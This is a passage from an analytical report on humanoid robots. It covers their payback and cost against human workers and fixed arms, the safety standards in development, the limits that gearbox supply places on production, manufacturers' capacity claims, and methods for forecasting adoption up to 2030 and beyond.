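Claims about payback, the time a robot takes to save as much as it cost, need the same scrutiny. Agility claims that a purchased Digit replacing about $200,000 of labour a year pays for itself in 1.1 years, according to Khaberni's *أول موظف لا يطلب راتبا ولا إجازة.. حلم الشركات يتحول إلى واقع*. That figure appears to be the $220,000 upfront cost divided by the yearly wages. Subtracting the $36,000 annual fee from the savings raises payback to 1.3 years, or to 3.4 years if the robot also works at half human throughput. If the robot covers only one shift of 40 hours a week, payback would take eight years even at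 full human throughput, longer than the robot is supposed to last.

IDTechEx's *Humanoid Robots Show Clearer ROI, But Commercial Success Depends on Effective Output* (2026) is more optimistic, calculating a payback of about six months in 2026 for heavily used robots and 15 months for moderately used ones. IDTechEx expects the average price to fall from $114,700 in 2024 to $37,000 in 2030, which implies about $79,000 in 2026 if the price falls by the same percentage each year. To recover that in six months, a robot would have to replace 5,200 hours a year of a $30-an-hour worker's labor, even if it cost nothing to run. At 40% of the worker's throughput, that would take 13,000 hours, but a year has only 8,760, so the six-month figure can't apply to the humanoids now working in most factories.

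Deloitte is more cautious, estimating that a first fleet of five robots costs $800,000 to $2 million and takes six years to break even, while each robot added later takes two. Much of the initial spending probably goes on preparing the site, so a company with only a few suitable jobs has a much weaker case for buying robots than one with fifty. NEXERY forecasts payback in under a year for labour-intensive plants, but only after robot prices fall to about 1.3 million koruna by the end of the decade. Volny notes that nobody has publicly documented a return from humanoids on a car assembly line.

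### High-wage and low-wage countries

In the United States, the illustrative robot at 40% throughput is slightly cheaper than Agility's $30.50 worker and about level with Sankar's. In China, the robot would cost more than a worker even at full human throughput. Live in the Future's rough figure for Chinese factory labour, $5.50 an hour, is good enough for this comparison. A minder would also be cheaper there, but that only cuts the robot's cost to about $6.70 an hour.

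If the price halved to $30,000 and throughput rose to 80%, the cost in China would be about $4.80 per human-equivalent hour, slightly less than the worker's. The Mercator Institute for China Studies estimates that the cost of Chinese humanoids must at least halve before they are commercially viable, according to Bloomberg Opinion's *Unitree’s Humanoids Have a Long March to Usefulness*. Hardware prices matter more in low-wage countries because supervision is cheap there. In high-wage countries, a robot that needs less help may be worth more than a cheaper one.

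China nevertheless buys most of the world's humanoids. Wage savings are unlikely to be the reason, and the evidence suggests that most buyers want robots for research, data collection or entertainment. Some Chinese factories expect labour shortages, however, and a manufacturer that can't fill a job should compare the robot's cost with the value of the lost output instead of the wage. IDTechEx also expects Chinese labour costs to grow faster than American ones, though from a lower base.

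### Competition from other machines

A general-purpose robot can cost less than a worker and still be a bad purchase if another machine does the job for less. When goods always travel the same route, a conveyor moves them continuously without having to grip them. A fixed arm is better for a repeated motion in one place. At the speeds reported from ZhaoFeng's workshop, an arm would have a relative throughput of 1.5.

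The arm needs new engineering for each job, so it becomes more expensive the more often the job changes. Suppose an arm costs $50,000 and runs 5,000 hours a year for five years, and each job needs $100,000 of tooling and programming. Before maintenance, the arm costs $4 per human-equivalent hour if the job stays the same for all five years, about $15 if it changes every year, and $28 if it changes every six months. The illustrative humanoid, at $27, is competitive only in the last of these cases, and only if teaching it each new job costs almost nothing. If its throughput doubled to 80%, it would be cheaper than the arm even when the job changed once a year.

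Specialised machines are also faster than humanoids at sorting parcels, though their lead has shrunk. The Robot Report gives about 1,000 parcels an hour for the best humanoid demonstrations and 1,300 to nearly 3,000 for specialised robots. Figure's robots averaged about 1,270 an hour in their contest with the intern, which is almost as fast as the slowest specialised robots.

The closest rivals to humanoids are wheeled robots that can do several jobs, which the research firm Gartner (2026) calls polyfunctional robots. Its example is a wheeled base with a telescopic arm that moves boxes, picks cases, scans stock and carries out inspections. Gartner expects these robots to give most companies more throughput per dollar than humanoids, because they usually break down less and use less energy. They would still count towards the deployment thresholds, so their success would hurt makers of legged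 robots without lowering a forecast for general-purpose robots.

Boston Dynamics built a humanoid to handle boxes, but its research led to a different machine that was faster, could work longer hours and fitted inside a truck, its founder Marc Raibert told Fortune (2023). Pierce of Kinisi likewise expects specialist or semi-specialist designs to be cheaper and more effective for businesses, though the company has an interest in saying so.

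### Are there enough jobs for humanoids?

The main argument for a human shape is that most factories and warehouses are built for human workers. The consultancy Bain argues that humanoids can work in these buildings without extensive refitting and can do a wide range of tasks. Volny reports that rebuilding a car plant for conventional automation often costs more than the machines. That cost and frequent product changes give humanoids a plausible market in older plants whose jobs are too varied for fixed arms.

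The research institute Fraunhofer IPA asked 113 German companies where they expected to use humanoids, according to Industriemagazin's *Humanoide Roboter vor dem Durchbruch?*. Moving materials was the most common answer (84%), followed by loading machines (79%) and grasping complex objects (62%). Only 35% mentioned assembly. Legs add least to the most common use, because wheels are enough to move materials across a flat floor.

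Melonee Wise, Agility Robotics' chief product officer in 2025, has argued that demand for humanoids is harder to find than the robots are to build. Her objection carries weight because Agility has sold humanoids to warehouses for longer than almost anyone. Customers of the Austrian machine builder Fill already ask about humanoids, but its chief technology officer, Alois Wiesinger, finds few suitable uses because industrial jobs demand so much precision and repeatability, according to Industriemagazin's *Während Europa noch testet, arbeiten Chinas humanoide Roboter bereits in Fabriken*. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, has conceded that his company hasn't worked out how to make humanoids truly useful.

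Agility's order book also supports Wise. The company reports more than $300 million in orders, but Sankar found that they all come from one customer, which would lease 1,000 robots for three years. The orders depend on Agility meeting milestones or specifications. The customer also receives warrants (rights to buy Agility shares) as the robots go into service, which is effectively a discount. In 2025, nearly two-thirds of Agility's $1.8 million in sales came from its investors and other related parties.

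Manufacturers dispute this. The chief technology officer of Humanoid, the British company that tested a robot at Siemens, said in an interview on Dailymotion that many potential customers already have a strategy for humanoids and his company had completed eight commercial proofs of concept. These strategies and trials show interest, but a company can run a trial without finding a hundred jobs for the robot.

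Wise is probably right about today's robots. At 40% throughput, only jobs that run around the clock in high-wage countries come close to covering the robot's cost, and few sites have many of them. But if throughput doubled, the illustrative robot would be worth buying even for a single shift in the United States, so far more workplaces would have a reason to buy one. Wise's objection therefore counts more against large sales in the next two years than against large sales in the 2030s.

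Buyers could more easily judge whether a robot costs less than a worker or a fixed machine if manufacturers reported useful output. In October 2026, AgiBot proposed a measure that multiplies the number of active robots by their autonomous hours and by their output relative to a benchmark, according to PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback*. If the benchmark is a human worker, the result is the number of human-equivalent hours worked. A buyer who also knew what the fleet cost could work out the cost of each of those hours.

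### When robots can work without barriers

A robot's ability to fit into existing buildings is worth less if it has to work behind a barrier. Every Digit Agility has deployed so far works in a fenced-off area. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, said a warehouse can't have 150 robots that each need walls measuring 10 by 20, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Assuming those dimensions are in feet, the enclosures alone would take up 30,000 square feet.

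The barriers are there mainly because humanoids can fall over. When someone presses the emergency stop on a conventional arm, the power goes off and brakes hold the arm in place. A two-legged robot needs power to balance, so cutting the power can make it fall on someone nearby. Digit 5 is 1.81 metres tall and weighs 129 kg.

Agility had this problem with an early Digit, which fell if it lost contact with an external safety controller, as Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes. The company then put a safety computer inside the robot and added a "category 1" stop. This stop cuts power to the motors only after the robot has come to a safe halt, as Heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains. Digit 5 also detects people nearby and can stop or sit down if someone comes too close. These measures don't help if the robot suddenly loses power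 or trips.

The existing safety standards don't cover this hazard. ISO 10218, which ISO revised in February 2025, covers industrial robots and their installation, and the United States has adopted it. The American version replaces the term "cobot" (a robot sold as safe to work beside people) with "collaborative application", according to van der Hoeven (2025), in *ANSI and A3 Publish Revised R15.06 Industrial Robot Safety Standard*. The change matters because an arm that is safe on its own can be dangerous when it holds a knife. But ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around, according to ISO's proposal for a new standard. The standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance, and the one for service robots excludes industrial sites.

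The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill the gap by covering industrial robots that need active control to stay upright, whether on legs or wheels. It was a working draft in June 2025 and had reached the committee draft stage by June 2026. Member countries still have to vote on a later draft, so publication before late 2027 would be quick. A second part, on installing these robots in real workplaces, hasn't been developed yet. Neither part will apply where the public has access, so shops and homes will need other rules.

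ISO standards are voluntary, so a manufacturer can sell a barrier-free robot before ISO 25785-1 is finished if the robot complies with local law. But without an agreed test, customers have to judge the robot's safety themselves. The engineering association IEEE (2025) warned that without dedicated standards, the market would either go ahead without adequate safety or stall. Its study group also called for measures of stability and tests of how robots behave when they fall, according to The Robot Report.

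Agility plans early access to Digit 5 in the first half of 2027 and general availability by the end of that year. It had earlier aimed for full availability in early 2027, according to OODA Loop's *Agility Robotics sharpens safety focus*. Given possible further delays and customers' own safety reviews, legged robots probably won't work beside people in large numbers before 2028. Wheeled robots that stay upright without power could do so sooner, because they avoid the problem of falling and the United States already has a three-part safety standard for industrial mobile robots.

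## How fast factories and suppliers could produce robots

If robots could do most manual jobs for less than people cost, employers would want far more of them than today's factories can build. In an April 2026 study, Denain and Rivière estimated how quickly production could rise in that case. They assumed that money would not limit the expansion and that engineers, managers and workers would run it without help from superintelligent AI. They did not estimate the probability that robots will become good enough to create such demand, so their results are limits on supply rather than a forecast of sales.

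### Factories and workers

A company with plenty of money could build a humanoid factory in China in six to nine months, though ten to twelve is more usual. The best precedent is Tesla's Shanghai plant, which went from groundbreaking to trial production of cars in eight months. In most Western countries, a new factory takes two years or more, but converting an existing car plant takes six to ten months. Ford, for example, took eight to ten months to switch a 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville to electric vehicles.

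Denain and Rivière estimated the floor space needed to make 10 million humanoids a year using figures for RoboFab, Agility Robotics' factory, which covers 70,000 square feet and has a target of 10,000 robots a year. They assumed it would reach 60% of that target, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year. Car factories make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot a year. At RoboFab's assumed output per square foot, making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

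Building each of those plants would take about 2,000 people, or 40,000 in total. Running them would take another 40,000 if they were staffed like battery plants, or 80,000 to 120,000 if they were staffed like car plants.

The density figure is based on RoboFab's target output, because the factory was making only 150 to 500 robots a year at the time. Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH lance une usine de 10 000 robots humanoïdes* (2026) provides a second figure, from a UBTECH plant that opened in Liuzhou on 12 September 2026. The plant has 14,000 square metres (about 151,000 square feet) and a stated capacity of over 10,000 robots a year. That is about 0.07 robots a year per square foot, so making 10 million a year would take 150 million square feet instead of 110 million. UBTECH's figure is also only a stated capacity, but the plant may be able to exceed it. At the advertised pace of one robot every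 ten minutes, it would make 10,000 in about 1,700 hours, so extra shifts could raise its output several times over.

The staffing estimate is less certain. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and at the same number of workers per square foot, 110 million square feet of factories would need nearly 800,000, more than six times the top of the range. Denain and Rivière discount this figure because large factories need fewer workers per robot. They are probably right, but nobody has run a humanoid factory large enough to show how many fewer. Even 800,000 workers would be under 0.3% of the world's manufacturing workforce, so a labor shortage might slow early production but wouldn't cap output.

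### Why gearboxes set the ceiling

An electric motor spins fast with little turning force, or torque, but a robot's joint needs to turn slowly with a lot of torque. A reducer is a compact gearbox between the two that trades speed for torque. With a ratio of 100 to 1, a motor turning 3,000 times a minute moves the joint at 30 turns a minute with almost 100 times the torque. The gears must fit very closely, because if a shoulder joint has a tenth of a degree of looseness, a hand 60 centimetres away can be off by a millimetre.

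Denain and Rivière calculated how many humanoids the world's current output of each component could supply:

- ceiling = world output per year ÷ number needed per robot

| Type of reducer | Where a humanoid uses it | World output per year | Needed per humanoid | Ceiling, humanoids per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | load-bearing joints such as the thighs | about 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
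| Cycloidal | often the elbows | about 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | tight spaces such as the wrists | about 12 million | 12 | 1,000,000 |

Planetary and cycloidal reducers therefore limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly eight times the pace of shipments in the third quarter of 2026. There are enough torque sensors and joint-angle encoders for 1.25 million robots a year, and enough servo motors for about 4.5 million. Cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring would not limit production. A million humanoids a year, for example, would use less than 0.1% of the cameras the world makes.

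Production could reach this ceiling only if every reducer went into a humanoid, but makers of industrial arms need reducers too. Factories install 600,000 arms a year. If each used just three cycloidal reducers, the arms would take 1.8 million of the 2 million available. Humanoid makers would have to outbid the arm makers, use a different design or wait for new supply.

Dexterous hands would further reduce the number of robots that could be built. The robot in the study's parts list has simple hands and 22 reducers in total. Denain and Rivière say Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators (powered joints) per hand, and they think hands that complex could at least triple the number of reducers per robot. If a humanoid needed 18 planetary reducers instead of six, today's output would be enough for only about 167,000 humanoids a year. Fingers also need much smaller gears, which existing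 suppliers may not have the capacity to make. But warehouse work and light manufacturing don't require full dexterity, and better software has often let robots do precise work with simple grippers.

The supply figures are uncertain. A million Optimus robots would need 14 million strain wave reducers, six times current world output, according to QbitAI's *特斯拉机器人明年交付，目标年产百万台！* (2026). That implies world output of about 2.3 million a year, a fifth of Denain and Rivière's figure. The two estimates may count different sizes or grades of gear. If the lower one is right, strain wave reducers are the tightest constraint and limit production to about 190,000 humanoids a year. QbitAI's count of 14 per robot also can't include many finger joints, so Optimus may need more.

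A shortage of planetary reducers would limit wheeled robots less than legged ones, because they don't need legs to carry their weight. The shortage might therefore shift production toward wheeled robots more than it reduces the total number of general-purpose robots.

Suppliers can also expand. Reducers must be accurate to within micrometres, but unlike computer chips, they don't have to be made in clean rooms. Chinese manufacturers are investing heavily, accept low margins and often work close to the companies that assemble robots. Denain and Rivière consider a doubling of output by 2028 and a quadrupling by 2030 reasonable minimums, and think strong demand could raise output 10- to 30-fold.

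The study's tables of component limits for humanoids omit computer chips. At Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December 2026, Elon Musk argued that today's suppliers can't provide enough chips for large numbers of Optimus robots (Modern Robotics & A.I., *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting*, 2026). Musk was also promoting Terafab, Tesla's planned chip factory, so his claim needs independent support. But robots do compete with data centres and cars for advanced chips, and that could limit robot production more than the study accounts for.

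### What past surges in production suggest

Wars are the closest precedents for a sudden, large rise in demand. Denain and Rivière compared annual production growth before and after several of them. The last column below shows the growth rate after divided by the rate before.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.2 |
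| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0-fold | 4.65-fold | about 4.7 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0-fold | 1.7-fold | about 1.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 1.2 |

Denain and Rivière use a range of 1.4 to 2.2, based on the cases they consider most comparable, which exclude rubber and drones. American rubber production grew fastest, but building the industry from almost nothing still took four years of wartime urgency and heavy government spending. Drone production barely accelerated by this measure, yet it grew from small workshops to over 2 million drones a year.

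They assumed that by the end of 2027 the world would be making about 200,000 humanoids a year and that production would be doubling every nine months, or growing 2.5-fold a year. They then multiplied this growth by 1.4 and 2.2, the low and high ends of this range, to get yearly growth of 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold. At those rates, production would reach roughly 10 million to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

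The top of that range is hard to defend, because no industry in the table grew 5.5-fold a year. The growth rate of fighter production more than doubled, but it started low, and an industry already growing 2.5-fold a year has less room to speed up. If humanoid production grew at the rates those industries reached, it would rise from 200,000 a year to 1.4 million at the pace of Soviet tanks, 4.4 million at the pace of American fighters and 20 million at the pace of synthetic rubber.

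In a comment on *How quickly could robots scale up*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project made a rough guess that wartime production of combat aircraft rose tenfold in one to two years and then about doubled each year. If robot production followed that pattern, starting from 200,000 robots, it would reach 4 million to 8 million a year by the end of 2030.

### A demand shock at the end of 2027

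Denain and Rivière's final estimates are lower than their historical comparison suggests, because they account for the time needed to build factories and the limited supply of reducers. If the shock came at the end of 2027, manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building capacity, leaving only about two years of full-speed production by the end of 2030. They judge that a rate of 1.5 million to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by then, and that 5 million to 10 million is plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and several waves of factories open on time. For production to exceed 15 million a year, things would have to go unusually well, and the robots would probably need to have simple hands.

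The starting point still looks reasonable. Robots shipped at an annual rate of about 64,000 in the third quarter of 2026, and doubling every nine months would raise that rate to about 230,000 by the end of 2027. But many of these robots are small models, whose makers have little experience with the gears and motors that a full-size industrial robot needs.

The lower estimate requires production to grow from 200,000 a year to 3 million in three years. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, a conservative assumption because Denain and Rivière expect the same pace just before the shock. The assumption about reducers is less conservative. A fourfold increase in reducer supply would be enough for 2 million humanoids a year, even if no other industry bought any. Reaching 3 million would take a sixfold increase or designs that use fewer reducers. That seems likely if buyers are desperate for robots, but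 less certain than "clearly achievable" suggests.

Suppliers would also have to believe that demand will last. Wartime governments guaranteed orders to their suppliers, and production collapsed once the wars ended. A gear maker that expands thirtyfold for robots could be left with idle machines if robots disappoint. If robots improve gradually, suppliers will have more time to expand, but customers will have less reason to pay very high prices.

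The biggest assumption is the shock itself, in which robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. That is only a year away, and today's robots are still far from that ability. Denain and Rivière chose the date to make the timing concrete. A later shock would delay the results, though production would then start from a larger base.

Even the bottom of their range, 1.5 million a year, is two and a half times the threshold for large deployment. Today's suppliers could easily support meaningful deployment, which is 60,000 productive robots a year. Manufacturing capacity is therefore unlikely to keep robots below either threshold for long. It matters more for how quickly factories could produce millions of robots after a breakthrough.

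### Announced capacity and actual output

Robot makers often announce a production line's capacity or a future output target, and both can be far above the number of robots they make.

| Maker | Stated capacity or target | Evidence of output |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 1 million a year at Fremont | production started by October 2026, no count published |
| AgiBot | not compared here | 20,000 built in total by September 2026 |
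| Unitree | 10,000 to 20,000 in 2026 | about 11,200 shipped in the first nine months |
| UBTECH | over 10,000 a year at Liuzhou | 1,079 full-size humanoids sold in 2025 |
| Figure | 12,000 a year on its first line | about 1,000 Figure 03 robots by November 2026 |
| Boston Dynamics | up to 30,000 a year at a planned US plant | factory deployment due to begin in 2028 |

**Tesla.** Tesla stopped making two car models at its Fremont plant in California early in 2026 and began producing Optimus there by October. That roughly fits the six to ten months that Denain and Rivière allow for converting a car plant. Musk expects it to take another year or slightly more to reach 20,000 robots a week, according to Tesla Mag. That rate equals 1.04 million a year, as iProfesional's *Musk quiere 20.000 robots Optimus por semana* calculates. If other converted plants take as long to increase output, Denain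 and Rivière's conversion times cover less than half the wait for large-scale production.

At the December meeting, Musk said a useful Optimus made at scale should arrive around the fourth quarter of 2027. He did not say how many robots Tesla would make, and Tesla's own report shows a dash instead of a figure for Optimus capacity (Hale, *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*, 2026). Tesla expects to deliver robots to outside customers around the end of 2027, starting with dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock industrial jobs (凤凰网科技, *特斯拉2026年股东大会*, 2026). It has also begun building a second plant in Austin, for which iProfesional reports a projected capacity of 10 million robots a year.

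Tesla looks very unlikely to be making 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027. That would be five times the worldwide output Denain and Rivière expect at that point. At 14 strain wave reducers per robot, Tesla would also need nearly 15 million reducers a year, more than even the higher estimate of world supply. When a shareholder raised the problem of gears, Musk replied that Tesla was inventing new ways to make them, but named no suppliers. Tesla says it makes almost all its own production equipment, so it may depend less on existing firms than its rivals do, but it would still have to develop new components, a durable hand and a fast production line at the same time. Terafab won't help with chips by then, since Tesla doesn't expect volume production there until late 2028. Musk said that making Optimus at scale is much harder than building prototypes, according to MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores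 Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage*, and Tesla has often missed its own dates.

**Figure.** In April 2026 Figure said it had demonstrated a pace of one Figure 03 per hour, up from one a day less than 120 days earlier, and had delivered over 350, according to eWeek's *Figure’s Humanoid Robot Factory Just Hit a Major Production Milestone*. At that pace, a factory running around the clock would make 8,760 robots a year, less than the 12,000 Figure had announced as the line's initial capacity. Six months at that pace would have added more than 4,000 robots, but total production was about 1,000 in November, according to *Новые человекоподобные роботы Figure 03 впервые самостоятельно покинули свой завод-изготовитель*, so the factory has run at a small fraction of the demonstrated rate. Quality may be one reason, since just over 80% of finished robots passed the final inspection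 in April and Figure called yield and cycle time its largest challenge. Figure may also have chosen to build fewer robots while it prepares the next model. It uses many of the robots for its own research and hasn't disclosed how many work for customers.

AgiBot has the strongest record of output. It reached 20,000 robots without the scale that Tesla plans, though many are small or wheeled. 聯合新聞網's *陸人形機器人加速商業落地* (2026) gives Unitree's 2026 target as 10,000 to 20,000 humanoids, and the company has already passed the lower end. These companies show that manufacturers can already build thousands of humanoids a quarter, at least for simpler models.

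ChinaTechNews' *China's Humanoid Robot Boom Moves to Mass Production* (2026) reports that UBTECH's Liuzhou plant can make about nine times as many robots in a year as the company sold full-size humanoids in 2025. UBTECH plans to make and deliver over 10,000 industrial humanoids across 2026 and 2027, which would leave much of the plant's capacity unused. Orders for industrial robots seem to limit the company more than factory space does.

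**Boston Dynamics.** Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics, plans to put about 25,000 Atlas humanoids into Hyundai and Kia factories over the next few years. The American plant that could build up to 30,000 a year is still being planned, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* (2026). Atlas is due to start sorting parts for assembly in 2028 and assembling them by 2030, as IT之家's *现代汽车计划部署2.5万台波士顿动力Atlas机器人，并建设年产能3万台的美国工厂* (2026) reports. At full speed the plant could build all 25,000 in ten months, so the slow schedule reflects how long Hyundai expects the robots to take to learn the work.

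Small consumer robots can scale much faster. PrimeBOT, a Chinese company whose models start at about $3,000, built its second 5,000 robots in two weeks, according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*. At that pace, it would build 130,000 a year. The same article says China expects to make over 100,000 humanoids in 2026. Since the world shipped only about 38,000 in the first nine months, China can reach that number only if the count includes many of these small robots. Chinese factories can assemble simple robots quickly, but these add little to the supply of robots strong enough for industrial work.

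### Robots that build robots

Robot arms already help make other robots. Capable humanoids could also work in component plants and on construction sites, including overnight. Adding more robots would then speed up construction of the factories that make them. Denain and Rivière mostly leave out this feedback because it would begin only after companies had deployed large numbers of capable robots.

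Replacing the workers who assemble robots would make little difference to this growth. In the study's example, at most 120,000 people run the factories that make 10 million humanoids a year. If each robot could do one person's job, less than five days of output would replace them all. Robots would make more difference further up the supply chain, if they helped to build reducer plants, machine tools and power stations faster than people can.

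Estimates of how fast robot production could grow vary widely. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd thinks converted car factories could raise production to a billion robots a year within five years if robots became capable enough, though he says it could take much longer. He guesses that help from superintelligent AI could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than any in history. Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* includes an estimate of 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion robots.

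Reaching a billion humanoids a year within five years seems too fast. The world makes roughly 90 million vehicles a year, and at Denain and Rivière's density, converting every car plant would produce only about 80 million humanoids a year. Robots are much smaller than cars, so a factory could probably fit more of them, but the shortage of reducers is harder to dismiss. At 22 per robot, a billion humanoids would need 22 billion reducers a year, about 1,300 times current production.

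*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* calculates how fast an economy could grow if robots and AI did all the work. It uses American data on what each industry buys from the others to estimate how quickly factories and machines could produce more of themselves. With today's production methods, such an economy could double about once a year if it reinvested everything, or about every two years at moderate rates of saving. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* estimates that reorganising production for speed could cut the fastest doubling time to between four and eight months.

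These limits apply to an economy that has already automated all its labour. Today's economy can't grow that fast right away because it makes too many consumer goods and services and too little machinery and metal. Part 1 says the transition would take several years. Commenters objected that doubling advanced chips every year might be impossible. The author replied that chips are a small share of the physical capital involved, but had not studied them in detail.

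Humanoid production has recently doubled in about seven months, so doubling every year would be slower than today's growth. But such rapid growth is easy only while the industry is tiny. Robots that build robots would matter most later, when they could keep production doubling after it had outgrown the existing supply of gears, factories and workers. If the demand shock came at the end of 2027, companies would probably not have a million capable robots until 2029 or 2030, so most of the effect of robots building robots would come in the 2030s.

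## How robot adoption is forecast and what current forecasts say

If robots become useful enough, factories could build millions of humanoids a year by the early 2030s. Forecasters also have to estimate demand, which they do in at least six ways. Bank forecasts for 2030 range from about 700,000 to 1.2 million humanoids sold worldwide, up from probably about 55,000 this year. These forecasts count all robots sold, but only about 10% of new robots today do paid, repeated work. If that share rises to 30% in 2030, the forecasts imply that humanoids would reach the threshold for meaningful deployment in 2028 or 2029.

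### Extending the trend

The simplest method takes current output and its doubling time, and assumes that the doubling continues:

- future output = current output × 2^(months elapsed ÷ doubling time in months)

The table starts from 50,000 humanoids in 2026.

| Doubling time | Doublings by 2030 | Output in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months (humanoids, 2022 to 2025) | 8 | 12.8 million |
| 10 months (four-legged robots) | 4.8 | 1.4 million |
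| 12 months | 4 | 800,000 |
| 24 months | 2 | 200,000 |
| 98 months (robot arms) | 0.5 | 70,000 |

A small error in the doubling time therefore produces a very large error in the forecast, and recent data don't give a precise doubling time. It was six months for production from 2022 to 2025 and about seven months for shipments between the last two half-years. Counterpoint's figures for the third quarter of 2026 imply eight or nine months. Growth may be slowing, but these numbers come from different counts, which could explain part of the apparent slowdown.

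Denain and Rivière extended the six-month trend to 2031 and got about 75 million humanoids, not far below the number of vehicles the world makes each year. They called this result much more speculative than their projections for other robots. One reason is that going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is far easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Another is that most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing.

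Denain and Rivière didn't dismiss the humanoid trend entirely. Humanoid production is growing faster than that of many other products at a similar stage, and makers have invested little in automated production lines because they haven't needed them. If humanoids become more useful, investing in those lines could keep production growing. They put more trust in the trend for four-legged robots, whose makers produced about 81,000 in 2025, largely for inspection, security and surveillance. Those customers mostly buy robots to do work, so ten months is a better guess than six for humanoids bought for the same reason. It is still only a guess, because walking around a site with a camera is much easier than handling parts.

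### Adoption curves

No market can double forever. A logistic curve starts out exponential and flattens as sales approach a ceiling:

- yearly sales = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate, and t₀ is the time when sales reach half the ceiling. Suppose sales are 50,000 in 2026 and would double every year in an unlimited market. The table shows what happens with three different ceilings.

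| Ceiling on yearly sales | 2027 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 95,000 | 460,000 | 960,000 |
| 10 million | 99,500 | 740,000 | 7.2 million |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 790,000 | 20 million |

The three forecasts for 2027 are within 5% of each other, but published counts of humanoids for the first half of 2026 differ by almost a factor of two. Even next year's data won't show whether the market will level off at 1 million robots a year or 100 million.

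The Bass model, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969, describes how buyers influence each other:

- new adopters in a year = (p + q × N ÷ M) × (M − N)

M is the number of customers who will eventually adopt the product, and N is the number who already have. The coefficient p is the yearly chance that a customer adopts independently, and q measures how strongly existing adopters persuade the rest.

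The ceiling, M, is just as hard to estimate here. While N is small, the formula is roughly pM + qN, so p and M affect the result only through their product. If 15,000 customers adopt in the first year, the market could equally be 1 million customers with p at 1.5% or 100 million with p at 0.015%. The model also counts only first purchases, so a carmaker that tries one robot and later orders a thousand counts as one adoption.

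Forecasters usually borrow the shape of the adoption curve from an older product, so their forecasts depend heavily on which product they choose. Bank of America expects humanoid shipments to grow more steeply than the early market for electric cars did, according to Fortune (2026). UBS also compares humanoids to electric cars, but it expects no "electric-car moment" for them before 2030, even though it raised its five-year forecasts sharply in September, according to Sina's *瑞银：人形机器人现曙光，但AI赋能传统机器人先落地* (2026). UBS has the better argument, because an electric car could do everything its buyer needed from the first day, apart from very long trips, and today's humanoids can't.

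### Learning curves

Manufacturers tend to get cheaper as they gain experience. A learning curve assumes that cost falls by a fixed share each time *cumulative* output doubles:

- cost = starting cost × (cumulative output ÷ starting cumulative output)^(−b)

Each doubling cuts the cost by 1 − 2^(−b), which is about 10% if b is 0.15.

Goldman Sachs expects the parts for an average humanoid to cost $19,668 in 2030, down from $27,744 in 2025, according to El Cronista's *El negocio de u$s 138.000 millones que ya eligió a sus acciones*. If sales grow smoothly between the years for which the bank gives figures, cumulative output will rise from about 20,000 robots in 2025 to 1.9 million in 2030, or six and a half doublings. The cost of parts would then fall by only about 5% each time cumulative output doubles. Bank of America expects the cost of parts for a Chinese-made humanoid to fall from $35,000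 to under $17,000, or about 10% per doubling on its own sales forecast.

Both rates are conservative. The price of solar panels has historically fallen by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, and at that rate the parts in Goldman's estimate would cost about $6,400 in 2030. But humanoids use motors, bearings and batteries that other industries already make in huge numbers, so a few million robots would add little to the experience of the companies that make those parts, though the gears and hands have more room to improve.

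An average price can also fall without any learning. Goldman expects capable humanoids to cost about $50,000 in 2035 and simple ones less than $10,000, so the average depends heavily on how many of each kind people buy. Its forecast average of $21,349 would be misleading in a calculation of whether a factory robot pays for itself.

The method's main weakness is that it is circular. The forecaster assumes high sales to project low costs, then uses the low costs to justify the high sales. A learning curve is useful for estimating what a robot will cost if a million are sold, but it can't show that customers will buy that many. Whether they do depends more on the robot's throughput and how much supervision it needs, both of which improve with software.

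### Counting the jobs robots could do

Most bank forecasts for 2040 to 2060 start from the labour market:

- robots in service = workers × automatable share × adoption rate ÷ workers replaced per robot

The robot in the earlier cost example works 5,000 hours a year at 40% of human throughput, so it does 2,000 hours of human work, or about one full-time job. IFR's density figure implies roughly 300 million manufacturing workers worldwide, while venture investor Activant Capital's study *Robots* (2026) gives 450 million. If robots could do 30% of the jobs in the lower estimate and employers automated a tenth of those, 9 million robots would be in service. Replacing them every five years would take 1.8 million robots a year.

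Other assumptions are just as easy to defend. An automatable share of 10% and an adoption rate of 2% give 600,000 robots, while 60% and 50% give 90 million. The adoption rate is the main problem, because it is what a forecaster is trying to find out. The method gives a rough upper limit on demand but does not predict when robots will be adopted.

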